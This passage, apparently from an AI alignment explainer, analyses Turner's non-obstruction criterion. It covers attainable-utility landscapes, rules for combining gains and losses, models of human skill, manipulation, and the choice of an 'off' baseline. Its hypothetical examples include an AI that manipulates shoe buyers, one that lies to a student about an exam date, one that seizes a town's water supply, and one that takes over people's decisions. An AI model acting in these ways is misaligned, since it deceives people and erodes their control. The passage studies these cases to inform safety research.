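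| Human goal | AI off | Paperclip maximiser | AI that blocks only torture | Dictator with today's human values | Empowering AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Live by today's human values | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Paint things blue | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Torture people | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. A human who wanted paperclips would get them without effort, while a human with almost any other goal would lose nearly everything. Turner calls this pattern spiky, meaning that humans can achieve a lot for a few goals and little for most others. He suspects that most policies that maximise a reward as far as possible have this effect. For people to do well with such an AI, its designers would have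 to give it exactly the goal that people really have.

**The AI that blocks only torture** helps people gather resources and is especially good at painting things blue, but nobody can get around it to torture anyone. Its landscape has a peak at blue paint and a deep trough at torture. It is non-obstructive unless S includes torture. Turner thinks an AI that refused to support plainly catastrophic or immoral goals would reduce the danger of deliberate misuse, but that such selective support would probably be hard to achieve. He worries more about accidents.

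**The dictator** rules according to the values people hold when they activate it, so they might be delighted at first. But as with the paperclip maximiser, people can achieve only a narrow range of goals while the AI is on, and the main difference is which goals those are. If people later change their minds about something important, or if the designers got a detail of human values wrong, people can achieve little of what they really want and can't change what the AI does. Turner therefore classes the dictator as obstructing most goals, even though it does exactly what people wanted at the start.

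**The empowering AI** makes people better at nearly everything and then leaves the future to them. Turner supposes that nobody can correct it. Researchers would ordinarily count that as a serious fault, but here the line with the AI on is above the line with it off everywhere, so the AI is non-obstructive for every goal shown. Turner finds it odd to object to such an AI because people can't modify it. In practice, people could rarely be sure in advance that an AI would raise the line everywhere, so he would still want one that they can correct.

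The last column shows that general help also makes a torturer more effective. Because Turner's game has only one human, the landscape includes the torturer's gain but not the victim's loss. A landscape that rises everywhere is therefore good for the person it describes, but we can infer much less from it about how everyone else is affected.

Turner also applied the definition to real systems, informally judging in November 2020 that calculators and the AIs of the time were non-obstructive for the goals of painting cars green, hoarding pebbles and eating cake. That judgement cannot be carried over to later systems. He also classed AIs that gradually reduce people's control over the future as obstructive, even if they are not superhuman.

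### Effects and intentions

All of these grades depend on what happens when people activate the AI, regardless of what the AI was trying to do. Suppose a nurse wants to visit her mother on her days off, and a scheduling assistant tries to keep those days free. If it misreads the rota and fills them with shifts, it has obstructed her goal.

Because this definition of non-obstruction depends on an AI's effects, Turner accepts some strange conclusions. For example, a friendly AI would count as obstructive if activating it happened to set off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. He distinguishes this from an intent-based version, in which the AI tries not to reduce what humans can achieve. The friendly AI would satisfy that version.

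A definition based on an AI's effects can be easier to test, because testers need no access to the AI's internals and do not have to assume that it was designed to maximise anything. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out this advantage for a behavioural definition of their own, and they treat non-obstruction as one way of formalising human control over an AI. Non-obstruction has only part of this advantage, because testers still need to know how people would act if they had goals they do not have.

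An AI's effects also depend on its circumstances. A hostile AI on an isolated computer may be non-obstructive today but become dangerous once someone connects it to a network. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, told Turner that he valued methods based on intent largely because he hoped they would work in any environment. Turner thought the landscape helped to explain why. If a capable AI is really trying to help, we need fewer assumptions about its surroundings to predict that its effects will be good.

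Turner also warns that defining non-obstruction in terms of effects may stop making sense as researchers relax the simplifying assumption that the human has a payoff function. They would then have to rely on some version based on intent.

### A tool for analysis

Turner does not propose training an AI to satisfy the inequality. He considers the landscape extremely hard to calculate and says nobody can fully work out the human policy function. When a critic objected to non-obstruction as a rule for choosing an AI's actions, he replied that it was no more a method for solving the alignment problem than Kepler's laws are a method for getting to the moon.

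He uses the definition to explain what several existing proposals have in common. Limiting an AI's impact, letting people correct it, and stopping it from pursuing its objective to extremes can all be seen as ways to avoid a spiky landscape. Researchers can also ask whether a new proposal would leave the landscape flat or raised, even if they can't calculate the value of any point on it.

Shah doubted the value of this explanation. Writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, he agreed that non-obstruction is a useful aim if the danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong reward function. If so, spikiness is the central problem and the three remedies make sense. But he disliked this view of the danger, and thought he was probably in the minority. In the comments he added that maximising expected utility is not a great model of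 what AI systems will be like by default.

Turner asked why the concept should depend on that account of the risk, since it deals only with the consequences of an AI's policy, whatever produced the policy. He also said he expected trouble from systems that learn to do bad things for various reasons, of which a badly specified reward is only one. Shah answered that he thought the analysis was not very useful under other accounts of the risk, but he did not think it was wrong.

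Turner is right about the scope of the definition. Suppose an assistant gives bad medical advice because it learned from unreliable text. It maximises nothing, but it lowers its users' attainable utility for recovering from an illness, so the inequality fails just as it would for a paperclip maximiser. Shah's point still holds, though, because the remedies for a maximiser do not carry over so easily to this assistant. Making it pursue its objective less hard would not improve its advice, and its designers could know that attainable utility has fallen without knowing what to fix.

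Shah also thought the standard was low, and said he would rather ask for an AI that is good than for one that is merely not bad. He argued that an AI that really tries to help makes people's lives better, whereas non-obstruction only guarantees that their lives do not get worse. Turner agreed that this kind of helpfulness is the stronger property. An AI that does nothing and costs almost nothing to run is non-obstructive for nearly any goal.

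## Combining gains and losses across many goals

Comparing the AI on with the AI off gives one impact for each goal. These impacts are usually a mix of gains and losses, and anyone deciding whether to activate the AI has to combine them into a single judgement. Non-obstruction is the strictest rule for doing this, because it rejects an AI that causes a loss on any goal in S. Other rules allow small losses or let gains on some goals make up for losses on others, and they can give opposite results for the same AI.

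### Five rules

Let d be the impact on a goal and w the weight of that goal. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

- **No loss:** d is zero or above for every goal in S.
- **No loss beyond a margin:** no goal loses more than some small amount.
- **Worst impact:** the lowest d in S.
- **Average change:** the sum of w × d. Power is average attainable utility, so this is the change in the person's power.
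- **Area between the curves:** the sum of w × |d|, which counts a loss of 0.5 the same as a gain of 0.5.

The table applies these rules to three AIs from the dish game, with equal weights and a margin of 0.5. A real margin would be much smaller, but the payoffs in the game are coarse.

| | Serves pancakes | Serves donuts | Offers all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts (pancake, donut and dog lover) | +0.5, −0.5, −1 | 0, 0, −0.5 | +0.5, 0, 0 |
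| No loss | fails | fails | passes |
| No loss above 0.5 | fails | passes | passes |
| Worst impact | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average change | −0.33 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Area between the curves | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The no-loss rule rejects both of the first two AIs, although one does much more damage. Its result does not depend on the size of a loss, the number of goals affected, or any gains. Adding a margin permits small losses but changes nothing else. The worst impact reflects the size of a loss, but only for a single goal, so an AI that lowers attainable utility by 0.5 for a hundred goals scores the same as one that lowers it by 0.5 for one goal and raises it for the other ninety-nine.

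The average includes every goal but doesn't show how the changes are spread. An average of zero could mean that no goal was affected, or that half the goals became hopeless while the other half became certain to be achieved.

The area does not show the direction of change. The AI that serves donuts only harms and the AI that offers a choice only helps, yet both score 0.17. Turner's dissertation calls this quantity attainable utility distance and defines it for one agent's best-case landscape in two situations, with rewards between 0 and 1. He proves that it is a distance in the mathematical sense, so it is the same in both directions, and swapping "on" and "off" would leave it unchanged.

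Turner also proves that the distance is never smaller than the size of the change in the average. The two are equal when the AI affects every goal in the same direction, so a gap between them shows that it helps some goals and hurts others. The total weighted losses and gains can also be calculated from these two numbers. For the AI that serves pancakes, the distance is 0.67 and the average falls by 0.33, so the weighted losses are (0.67 + 0.33) / 2, or 0.5, and the weighted gains are (0.67 − 0.33) / 2, or 0.17.

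### No loss and average power

An AI that causes no loss on any goal cannot lower average power, as Turner notes in his 2020 essay. If every weight w and every change d is zero or above, then every product w × d is too, and so is their sum.

The average can show that there was no loss on any goal only if it stays the same or rises under every possible weighting. One possible weighting puts all the weight on a single goal, so a loss on that goal would lower the average under that weighting.

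A single weighting proves much less. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the AI that serves pancakes changes average power by

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.25

Average power has gone up, but the dog lover can no longer achieve their goal. If S contains infinitely many goals, a smooth weighting gives each goal a weight of zero, so one of them could become impossible without changing the average.

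### Weights and units

With equal weights, the AI scores −0.33. Only the weights differ between the two calculations, so they account for the change from harmful to beneficial. Anyone who claims that an AI raised average human power therefore has to say which weights they used and why.

The units of each goal matter just as much. Suppose somebody multiplies the pancake lover's payoffs by ten, so that pancakes are worth 10 and donuts 5. As with the auxiliary rewards in AUP, the new units change none of this person's choices, even between gambles. But the impact on this goal is now +5, and the equal-weight average is

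(5 − 0.5 − 1) / 3 = +1.17

The verdict has flipped again, just as it would if the pancake lover's goal had ten times the weight of each of the others. We could not tell from the pancake lover's choices whether the factor of ten is right. Averaging over goals always involves a judgement about how much success at one goal is worth compared with success at another, even if nobody made it deliberately. The no-loss rule avoids this judgement because multiplying payoffs by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain.

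A common remedy is to normalise the payoffs, for example by rescaling each goal so that its worst ending counts as 0 and its best as 1. This removes the factor of ten and brings the average back to −0.33. It also stops a goal from dominating the average just because its payoffs are in pence instead of pounds.

However, the result depends on which endings are on the list. Suppose the designers add a feast that neither the human nor the AI can provide. The donut lover and the dog lover would value it at 10, and the pancake lover at 0. Rescaling divides the two losses by ten, so the impacts become +0.5, −0.05 and −0.1, and the average changes from negative to +0.12.

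Measuring each change as a percentage of the baseline avoids the feast problem but can change whether the average is a gain or a loss. If attainable utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for one goal and falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for another, the average change is −0.1. In percentages, the first goal gains 200% and the second loses 44%, an average gain of 78%.

Normalisation cannot establish that two goals should have the same range. For example, after rescaling, "find the missing teaspoon" and "recover from cancer" both run from 0 to 1.

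### Goals as events

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treat every goal as an event that either happens or doesn't. A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they bring the event about, discounted for delay. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody has to choose an arbitrary scale, and there can be no "utility monsters", whose payoffs are so large that they outweigh everything else in a total.

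This scheme works less well for goals that can be met to different degrees. "Earn as much as possible" has to be split into "earn at least £20,000", "earn at least £30,000" and so on, and the number of steps then determines how much weight money gets relative to other goals.

To combine the goals, Heitzig and Potham start from conditions that a measure of one person's power should meet. For instance, the ranking of two situations should not depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both, and adding an unattainable goal to the list should change nothing. They prove that seven such conditions lead to one family of formulas. Measured in bits, with C for capability, it is

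power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals), with ζ greater than 1

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests setting ζ (zeta) to 2, which squares each outcome's probability before summing. In its example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes at 50% each, has a sum of 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits. Without the squaring, both sums would be 2.

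This preference for reliability is one of the seven conditions. It requires power to increase whenever capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which gives an AI a reason to make people's options dependable. But it can also favour concentrating capability in a few goals at the expense of the rest. Suppose a person has a capability of 0.5 for each of ten goals, and an AI makes three of them certain and seven impossible. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the sum of squares rises from 2.5 to 3, so the person's measured power increases. Heitzig and Potham penalise inequality between people in a later step, but this does not protect the seven lost goals.

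### Which goals to include

The no-loss rule cannot work if S contains every conceivable goal, because any AI that changes anything causes a loss on some goal. One such goal gives 1 to the exact future without that AI and 0 to every other future. A simpler one, which Turner leaves out, is "No AI is ever activated".

A goal that gives every ending the same payoff always has an impact of zero, so including it doesn't affect the no-loss rule but does pull an average toward zero. If all goals are weighted equally, adding ninety such goals to ten others shrinks the average impact to a tenth of its size.

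Near-duplicates do more damage because they act as hidden weights. Suppose S contains eight versions of the pancake lover's goal, one for each topping, along with one donut goal and one dog goal. If each pancake goal gains 0.5, the equal-weight average over the ten goals is

(8 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 1) / 10 = +0.25

The weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gave the same result earlier. Duplicates do not affect the no-loss rule or the worst impact.

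Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all listed goals alike, so it is open to the same distortion. They require the list to be broad enough that every possible state of the world satisfies at least one goal. Their earlier paper also suggests dividing the possible endings into non-overlapping groups and treating each group as one goal. This prevents double counting, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the endings, such as whether those involving pancakes form one group or eight. The paper advises against making every state a separate goal, partly because the results would not hold up well if the AI's model of the world became more detailed. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from the general human goals that language models have learned to represent, which would not require data about any particular person's goals.

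If S includes harmful goals such as fraud, an AI can fail the no-loss test by preventing harm. An AI that declines to help a fraudster passes, because the fraudster's prospects don't change, but one that warns the victims fails, because the warning lowers the fraudster's prospects. Removing fraud from S fixes this, but the designers then have to make a moral judgment about which goals are harmful. Removing fraud also does nothing to discourage the AI from making fraud easier. To discourage that, the designers would have to count gains for fraud against the AI, or include in S the goals of the people fraud harms.

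Designers could avoid such judgements by including every goal together with its exact opposite. If the AI imposes an ending worth 0.7 to a goal, it is worth −0.7 to the opposite goal, and the two cancel. Without the AI, a competent person with the first goal would steer towards the best ending within reach, and a person with the opposite goal would steer towards the worst. If those endings are worth 0.9 and 0.2 to the first goal, the two people can expect 0.9 and −0.2, a total of 0.7. Imposing any single ending therefore lowers the average. This average measures how much control people have, but it no longer distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

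### Goals people might come to hold

If a measure counted only people's present goals, a dictator who rules by today's values would score highest, because the measure would leave out anything people might want later. Economists have studied a similar problem in how people choose between sets of options.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later, like someone who books a restaurant before deciding what to eat. The person has a preference for flexibility if they consider a set at least as good as any smaller set within it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either menu alone. That would make no sense for someone who already knew what they would order, because the combined menu would be worth only as much as the better of the two. Kreps proved that a person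 who chooses in this way, under some weak conditions, behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In its simplest form, the calculation is

value of a menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × payoff of the best item for that taste)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance she will want steak tomorrow and a 40% chance she will want salad. The dish she wants is worth 1 and the other 0.2. A menu with only steak is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.68, and a menu with only salad is worth 0.52. A menu with both is worth 1, so she should be willing to give up to 0.32 to keep both dishes available.

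She averages attainable utility over the tastes she might turn out to have, treating each taste as a goal and weighting it by its probability. This gives the designers of a measure a reason to include goals that nobody holds yet, and to weight them by how likely people are to adopt them.

Her calculation does not always support the no-loss rule. If another restaurant served only steak, worth 2 to her when she wanted steak, its menu would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.28. She would book it, accepting a loss if she turned out to want salad. The calculation and the rule are sure to agree only when the new menu contains everything on the old one and the extra choices do not confuse her.

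The problem of units also returns. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs. A 60% chance of caring about steak leads to the same choice of menu as a 30% chance of caring twice as much. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show that observing both the choice of menu and the later choice of dish can separate them, if the person correctly anticipates what they will choose. If the woman orders steak on 60% of evenings, an observer can infer the probability from her orders, and then infer from her choice of menus how much she cares. But nobody can observe the later choices for a goal that people have not yet adopted.

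### When a small loss blocks a large gain

Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, objected to the no-loss rule in a reply to Turner's essay. He compared an AI whose impacts are (+1, 0, ..., 0) with one whose impacts are (−1, +10, ..., +10). The first helps slightly with one goal and does nothing for the rest, while the second slightly harms one goal and greatly helps all the others. With a hundred goals and equal weights, the average changes are +0.01 and +9.89, but only the first AI passes the no-loss rule. Collman thought giving an AI an incentive to prefer the first result was asking for trouble. He did not want to limit an AI to what economists call Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

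He was particularly concerned about useful information. Suppose a couple are about to build a house. They may turn out to want the largest possible garden or a home that suits an elderly parent, but at this stage both aims lead them to the same plan. That plan gives an attainable utility of 1 for the garden but only 0.4 for the parent. An AI knows of another layout that would give 0.99 for the garden and 1 for the parent.

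If the AI mentions the layout, the couple will probably choose it, because they do not yet know which aim will matter more. Mentioning it therefore causes a loss of 0.01 for the garden and a gain of 0.6 for the parent. The no-loss rule rejects an AI that tells them and accepts one that keeps quiet. The loss arises only because the couple are unsure of their goal. If they were certain they wanted the garden, they could ignore the advice. In Kreps's account, this kind of uncertainty makes flexibility valuable, so the rule works badly in the situation where looking at many goals should help most.

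Turner replied that the landscape provides only a partial ordering of AI designs. If one AI's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the first is the better design, but if the curves cross, the landscape alone does not determine which is better. He agreed that people can and should aim higher than non-obstruction.

Collman at first preferred to maximise the total over a well-chosen S, which amounts to maximising average power. He later decided that this missed the point because it looked nothing like corrigibility, which is people's ability to correct an AI. An AI that maximises a total may sacrifice any one goal, including the one people eventually discover they have, if the others gain enough.

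### A margin of 2%

Turner and Collman agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. In Collman's version, the human's attainable utility with the AI on must be at least 98% of the baseline for every goal in S. The AI could then tell the couple about the other layout, because the garden keeps 99% of its value. Collman also wanted to allow for long reflection before people commit to anything. He thought even a few thousand years of it would probably reduce attainable utility by less than 2%.

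The margin does not resolve Collman's more general objection. Whether (−1, +10, ..., +10) passes depends on the baseline of the first goal, which the list of impacts does not include. If the baseline is 100, a loss of 1 is acceptable, but if it is 10, the AI fails, however much the other goals gain. Collman wanted to calculate the right margin for a given set of goals, but he did not see how.

A percentage also requires a meaningful zero. The dog lover goes from 1 to 0 when the AI serves pancakes, which is a complete loss. Adding 99 to every payoff in that goal wouldn't change the dog lover's choices, but the fall would then be from 100 to 99 and the AI would pass. Negative payoffs make the rule too strict. If a goal scores −1 for each minute of pain and the baseline is −100, then 98% of the baseline is −98, so an AI that changed nothing would fail. Treating goals as events avoids both problems,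 because a probability of zero has a fixed meaning.

Even when probabilities are included, an AI passes if it has a 2% chance of making every goal impossible and otherwise leaves people exactly as they were, because each goal keeps 98% of its baseline value on average. Only the stricter form of non-obstruction, which applies throughout the game, would reject this AI.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a company updates its AI regularly and compares each version only with the one before, each update could pass while removing 2% of a person's remaining attainable utility for a goal. After 35 such updates, less than half would be left. Comparing each version with the original situation would prevent this, as long as somebody can still estimate what people would have achieved without any of the updates.

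## Modelling human skill and the world without the AI

Calculating an AI's impact requires predicting how people would act if they had other goals, and what the world would be like if the AI had stayed off. Nobody can observe either one while the AI is on and people are pursuing their actual goals. A mistake in either prediction can make a dangerous AI look harmless.

### Why pol(P) must include human limits

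The human policy function, pol(P), covers situations with and without the AI, so it appears on both sides of the inequality. If P is "paint the walls blue", pol(P) includes what the person would do if the shop had run out of blue paint, and what they would do if an AI had bought it all.

In a short talk on power in June 2020, Turner gave an example of a calculation that leaves out human limits. In it, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. A perfect planner would perform the twitches and then pursue whatever goal it had. By a best-case calculation, you are therefore still quite powerful.

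Turner's remedy was to ask what an algorithm of roughly human ability could achieve in your place. The algorithm takes a goal and a record of what you have observed so far and returns a policy. The algorithm would not find the twitches, so they no longer count as an option. Ben Pace, who was in the audience, asked how to define which options a person can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited record or stopping its search after a certain time, but he said he had no clean answer yet.

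The same error can hide an AI's effect on people. Suppose an AI takes over a town's water supply and sends nearly all the water to a factory. The residents could regain control by setting forty valves in a particular order, but none of them knows the order. The table gives invented figures for the goal "keep the town's gardens alive".

| Assumed skill of the residents | AI off | AI on | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
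| Perfect planners | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Their real skill | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Almost no skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Residents modelled as perfect planners would set the valves correctly at the first attempt, so the AI appears not to reduce what they can achieve. Underrating the residents gives the same result, because they then appear unable to keep the gardens alive even without the AI.

Turner's 2020 essay points out that how spiky the landscape becomes depends on pol, the policy people are assumed to follow for each goal, as well as on the AI's policy. In its example, if people were far more intelligent than a paperclip maximiser, the maximiser could not get in their way, and switching it on might hardly matter. Modelling people as that capable would therefore lead us to judge a machine harmless even if it would ruin real people. We would also overlook most of the good an AI can do, since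 a perfect planner with all the facts has no use for advice.

### Building a model of a fallible person

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* contains an explicit model of a person with limited skill. The person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise plans, but not perfectly:

chance of an action = ν × (chance under habit) + (1 − ν) × (chance under noisy planning)

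Here ν (nu) is the share of the time that the person acts from habit. Under noisy planning, the chance of each action is proportional to e^(β × Q), where Q is how good the person thinks the action is for their goal. When β (beta) is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they more reliably choose the action they think is best.

A commuter wants to catch a train. A new route gives an 80% chance of catching it, and the familiar route gives 50%. With β at 5, the commuter picks the new route about 82% of the time when planning noisily. If they follow habit on a fifth of days and always take the familiar route on those days, they take the new route on about 65% of days overall. Their attainable utility is then 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.70, compared with 0.8 if they always took the new route. An AI can narrow this gap without changing the train service, for example by making the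 two routes easier to compare, which raises β.

The model also gives people fixed and possibly wrong beliefs about how others behave. It therefore has to estimate both what a person expects from each action, which determines what they do, and what they will actually achieve. Only the second estimate counts towards their power.

The model deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that people expect the worst from an AI, within whatever commitments it has made. This is meant to give the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly. The assumption may be sensible in an objective for an AI, but it could mislead someone trying to predict what people would really do. In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham take the human policy function as given, and people adapt to what the AI has done so far but not to its policy, which they cannot see.

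### Why watching people is not enough

Researchers cannot learn pol from people's behaviour alone, however long they watch, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and so is the same kind of object as pol. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one.

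Suppose a man always takes the stairs at work. He may want exercise and be good at getting it. He may want to rest and be so bad at it that he always does the opposite. Or he may want nothing in particular and climb the stairs out of habit. All three explanations predict his behaviour perfectly, so more observation would not show which one is true.

Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour may not reveal their goal. An account that reverses both the person's goal and their competence is about as simple as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs, and an account with no goal is simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that any realistic account is more complicated than these because it has to specify the size of every human bias. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they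 cannot get from observation.

An AI's measured impact depends on which account is right. Suppose a building-management AI shuts down the lift. On the first account, the man would have taken the lift if his goal had been to rest, so the AI lowers his attainable utility for resting. On the account based on habit, he would have climbed the stairs whatever his goal was, so the AI doesn't change his attainable utility. Non-obstruction requires knowing the planner, but not which goal he actually has. Experimenters could study the planner by giving volunteers a goal and watching them pursue it, though they would have to assume that the volunteers really adopted the goal.

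### Manipulation as a choice that stops varying

Turner's example of a shoe buyer shows how manipulation affects the calculated impact. The buyer asks an AI for help and ends up with a blue pair, whatever colour they liked at the start. Suppose that buyers without the AI have an 80% chance of getting the colour they like, while buyers with it always get blue. The AI's impact is then +0.2 for the goal of buying blue shoes and −0.8 for the goal of buying black, red or brown ones.

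The loss appears only when someone works out what the same buyer would have done with other tastes. No single sale shows it, because a buyer who liked blue all along was served well. Turner finds the idea of unwanted manipulation vague and expects a good formal theory to account for it indirectly, as this calculation does.

People may all make the same choice, whatever their preferences, without having been manipulated. If an assistant warns drivers that a bridge has collapsed, they all take the tunnel, including those who prefer the bridge. The warning leaves them better off than they would have been without it, unlike the shoe adviser's influence, which makes most buyers worse off.

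An AI can deceive people and still count as non-obstructive. Suppose an assistant tells a student that an exam is a week earlier than it is, so that she revises in time. If the lie doesn't lower her attainable utility for any goal in the set S, the assistant is non-obstructive. An AI could even learn each person's goal and take over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI has a reason to do this if it serves an irrational person's preferences as well as possible. If someone would achieve a utility of 0.6 by their own choices and 0.9 under the AI's control, their attainable utility rises by 0.3. Their loss of control would count against the AI only if S included a goal such as "make my own decisions".

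### Changing what people want

A different kind of manipulation changes the preferences themselves. Suppose an AI spends months persuading a man who likes brown shoes that brown is ugly, until he wants blue ones. The shop still sells both, so a person who wanted either colour could get it. If the model holds each supposed goal fixed, the AI has changed which point on the landscape describes this man but has not lowered any point.

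*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as both setting goals and achieving them. In these terms, attainable utility measures how well people can achieve their goals, but not whether they still set those goals themselves.

One way to include such changes is to let the policy function cover what people do after someone has influenced them. Armstrong and Mindermann do this in an appendix, where a person's policy includes their behaviour under manipulative advertising, drugs or coercion. An AI overrides a person's goal if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that goal badly. The man who now buys blue shoes serves his original goal badly, so the persuasion counts against the AI.

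We have to decide whether he still has his old goal and now pursues it badly, or has a new goal and pursues it well, and his behaviour cannot settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that their definition has no natural zero, so an AI that merely fails to make somebody perfectly rational counts as overriding their goal. Comparing with the off state would provide a zero, but it would not tell us which of the man's goals to use.

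*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change, and whether an AI is aligned if the person's earlier self would be horrified by the result. It argues that common training methods, including those used for recommender systems, may reward an AI for influencing what its users want. Judging every change by the person's earlier preferences would catch such influence, but it would also count against a teacher whose pupil gives up a childhood ambition after learning more about it.

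### When people make mistakes

Collman objected that the guarantee can disappear if the AI assumes people are competent. An AI could ensure that people do well at P if they follow a policy that serves P well, but leave them open to arbitrarily bad consequences if they act in any other way. Collman compared this to leaving people on a knife-edge between chasms and blaming them for falling. A calculation that treats pol(P) as a good policy would pass this AI.

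Suppose an AI redesigns a chemical plant whose operators have an attainable utility of 0.5 for their production goal. The new plant gives them 0.9 if they make no errors, but one wrong valve setting destroys it. If the calculation assumes the operators never make this error, the AI passes. If they have a 50% chance of making it, their attainable utility is 0.45, and the AI fails.

Collman applied the same objection to Turner's AI that hands over money and shuts itself off, which was supposed to help even people with opposite goals, P and −P. If people with goal −P used software with a hidden bug that drops the minus sign, they would spend the money promoting P and end up worse off than without the money. A better AI would tell them to wait and fix the bug, but a strict no-loss rule might forbid this if the delay left people with goal P any worse off.

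Turner replied that he had not claimed the gift would help every possible human. If people pursue their goals badly enough, even an AI they can correct will not give them good results. He thought real people were reasonably competent at the goals that matter, and that Collman's cases did not undermine non-obstruction as an explanation of why people want correctable AIs.

The definition can handle the chemical plant example, since pol(P) is supposed to include the operators' mistakes. Real mistakes are hard to predict, so someone might replace pol(P) with a more competent human, and Collman's objection is strongest against that replacement. But including mistakes also affects the AI-off side of the comparison, which led Collman to a further objection.

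### A baseline of better-informed people

Collman also wanted to stop the no-loss rule from rewarding an AI for withholding useful information. He suggested comparing against a world where the AI is off but people know everything it knows.

This works well for the couple who are about to build a house. In the ordinary baseline, they have never heard of the alternative layout the AI knows about, so the figures to match are 1 for the garden and 0.4 for the parent. In Collman's baseline, they know about the layout and would choose it, so the figures become 0.99 and 1. The AI now passes if it mentions the layout and fails if it doesn't.

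Collman soon came to doubt the idea. He thought it in effect told the AI to assume that people are better informed than they are, which brings back the knife-edge. The AI could again take actions that would work out well if people knew that much but are disastrous for people as they are. He concluded that such assumptions are safe only if they are true, and that it would be very hard to ensure that people know everything the AI knows even when the AI is off.

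One could try to avoid this by assuming extra knowledge only when the AI is off and modelling people as they really are when it is on. The standard may then become impossible to meet. A translation program that knows forty languages would have to leave its users at least as well off as if they knew all forty themselves, and it could fail that test even if it helped everybody who used it.

### What "off" means

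AUP's designers had to choose between three baselines. Non-obstruction has only one, the world with the AI off, but that world can be imagined in several ways.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an unusually concrete description of the world without the AI. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The world without the AI is the one in which the gas blocks the signal. A random failure is useful because the reason the AI is off can affect the comparison. If the AI is off because its engineers discovered a danger, or because a war has cut the power, the comparison includes the effects of the danger or the war.

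Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running. Otherwise, some of the difference between the world with the AI on and the world with it off comes from people's reactions to its existence, such as newspaper articles and new laws, rather than from the AI's decisions.

Even with a clear definition of "off", several cases give strange results.

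If a hostile AI from another laboratory will soon kill everyone, then attainable utility with the AI being assessed switched off is close to zero for every goal that requires people to be alive. If the AI being assessed kills everyone first, it barely reduces attainable utility for those goals, so it counts as non-obstructive. Turner accepts this as a consequence of defining obstruction by effects. He suggests keeping such events out of the comparison by imagining that people pursue their goals for only a month or so.

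If a company leaves its AI off, somebody else may switch on a different one. Suppose people have an attainable utility of 0.6 on their own, 0.4 with the company's AI and 0.3 with a rival's. If the rival's AI would run whenever the company's stays off, the company's AI has an impact of +0.1 relative to that alternative, but −0.2 relative to having no AI. The +0.1 figure is the relevant one for the company's decision, but it doesn't show that both products reduce people's control over their lives. Turner called it silly to use a baseline in which a second AI destroys the world, at least for the kind of analysis he had in mind.

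Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the gas blocked the signal, the engineers would probably restart the AI. One reader of Turner's essay called the result a hall of mirrors, because behind each AI that fails to start is another very similar one. The off landscape then becomes almost identical to the on landscape.

Suppose an AI lowers attainable utility for some goal from 0.5 to 0.2. If there is a 99% chance that people would start an identical copy after a failure, attainable utility in the off state is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.203. Attainable utility with the AI on is 0.2, which is more than 98% of 0.203, so the AI passes even with Collman's margin of 2%. Turner answered that the off state should be read sensibly, as what people would achieve if they tried to reach their goals using their own power. He said he would not be tempted to switch on a similar AI in that situation.

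**Tiny causes have large effects.** Turner gives the example of a friendly AI that accidentally sets off a nuclear bomb. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a milder case, in which an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. Because there are apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. They argue that this should not count as a large impact, since many other small events could have had the same result, and they propose counting only the differences that somebody could have predicted.

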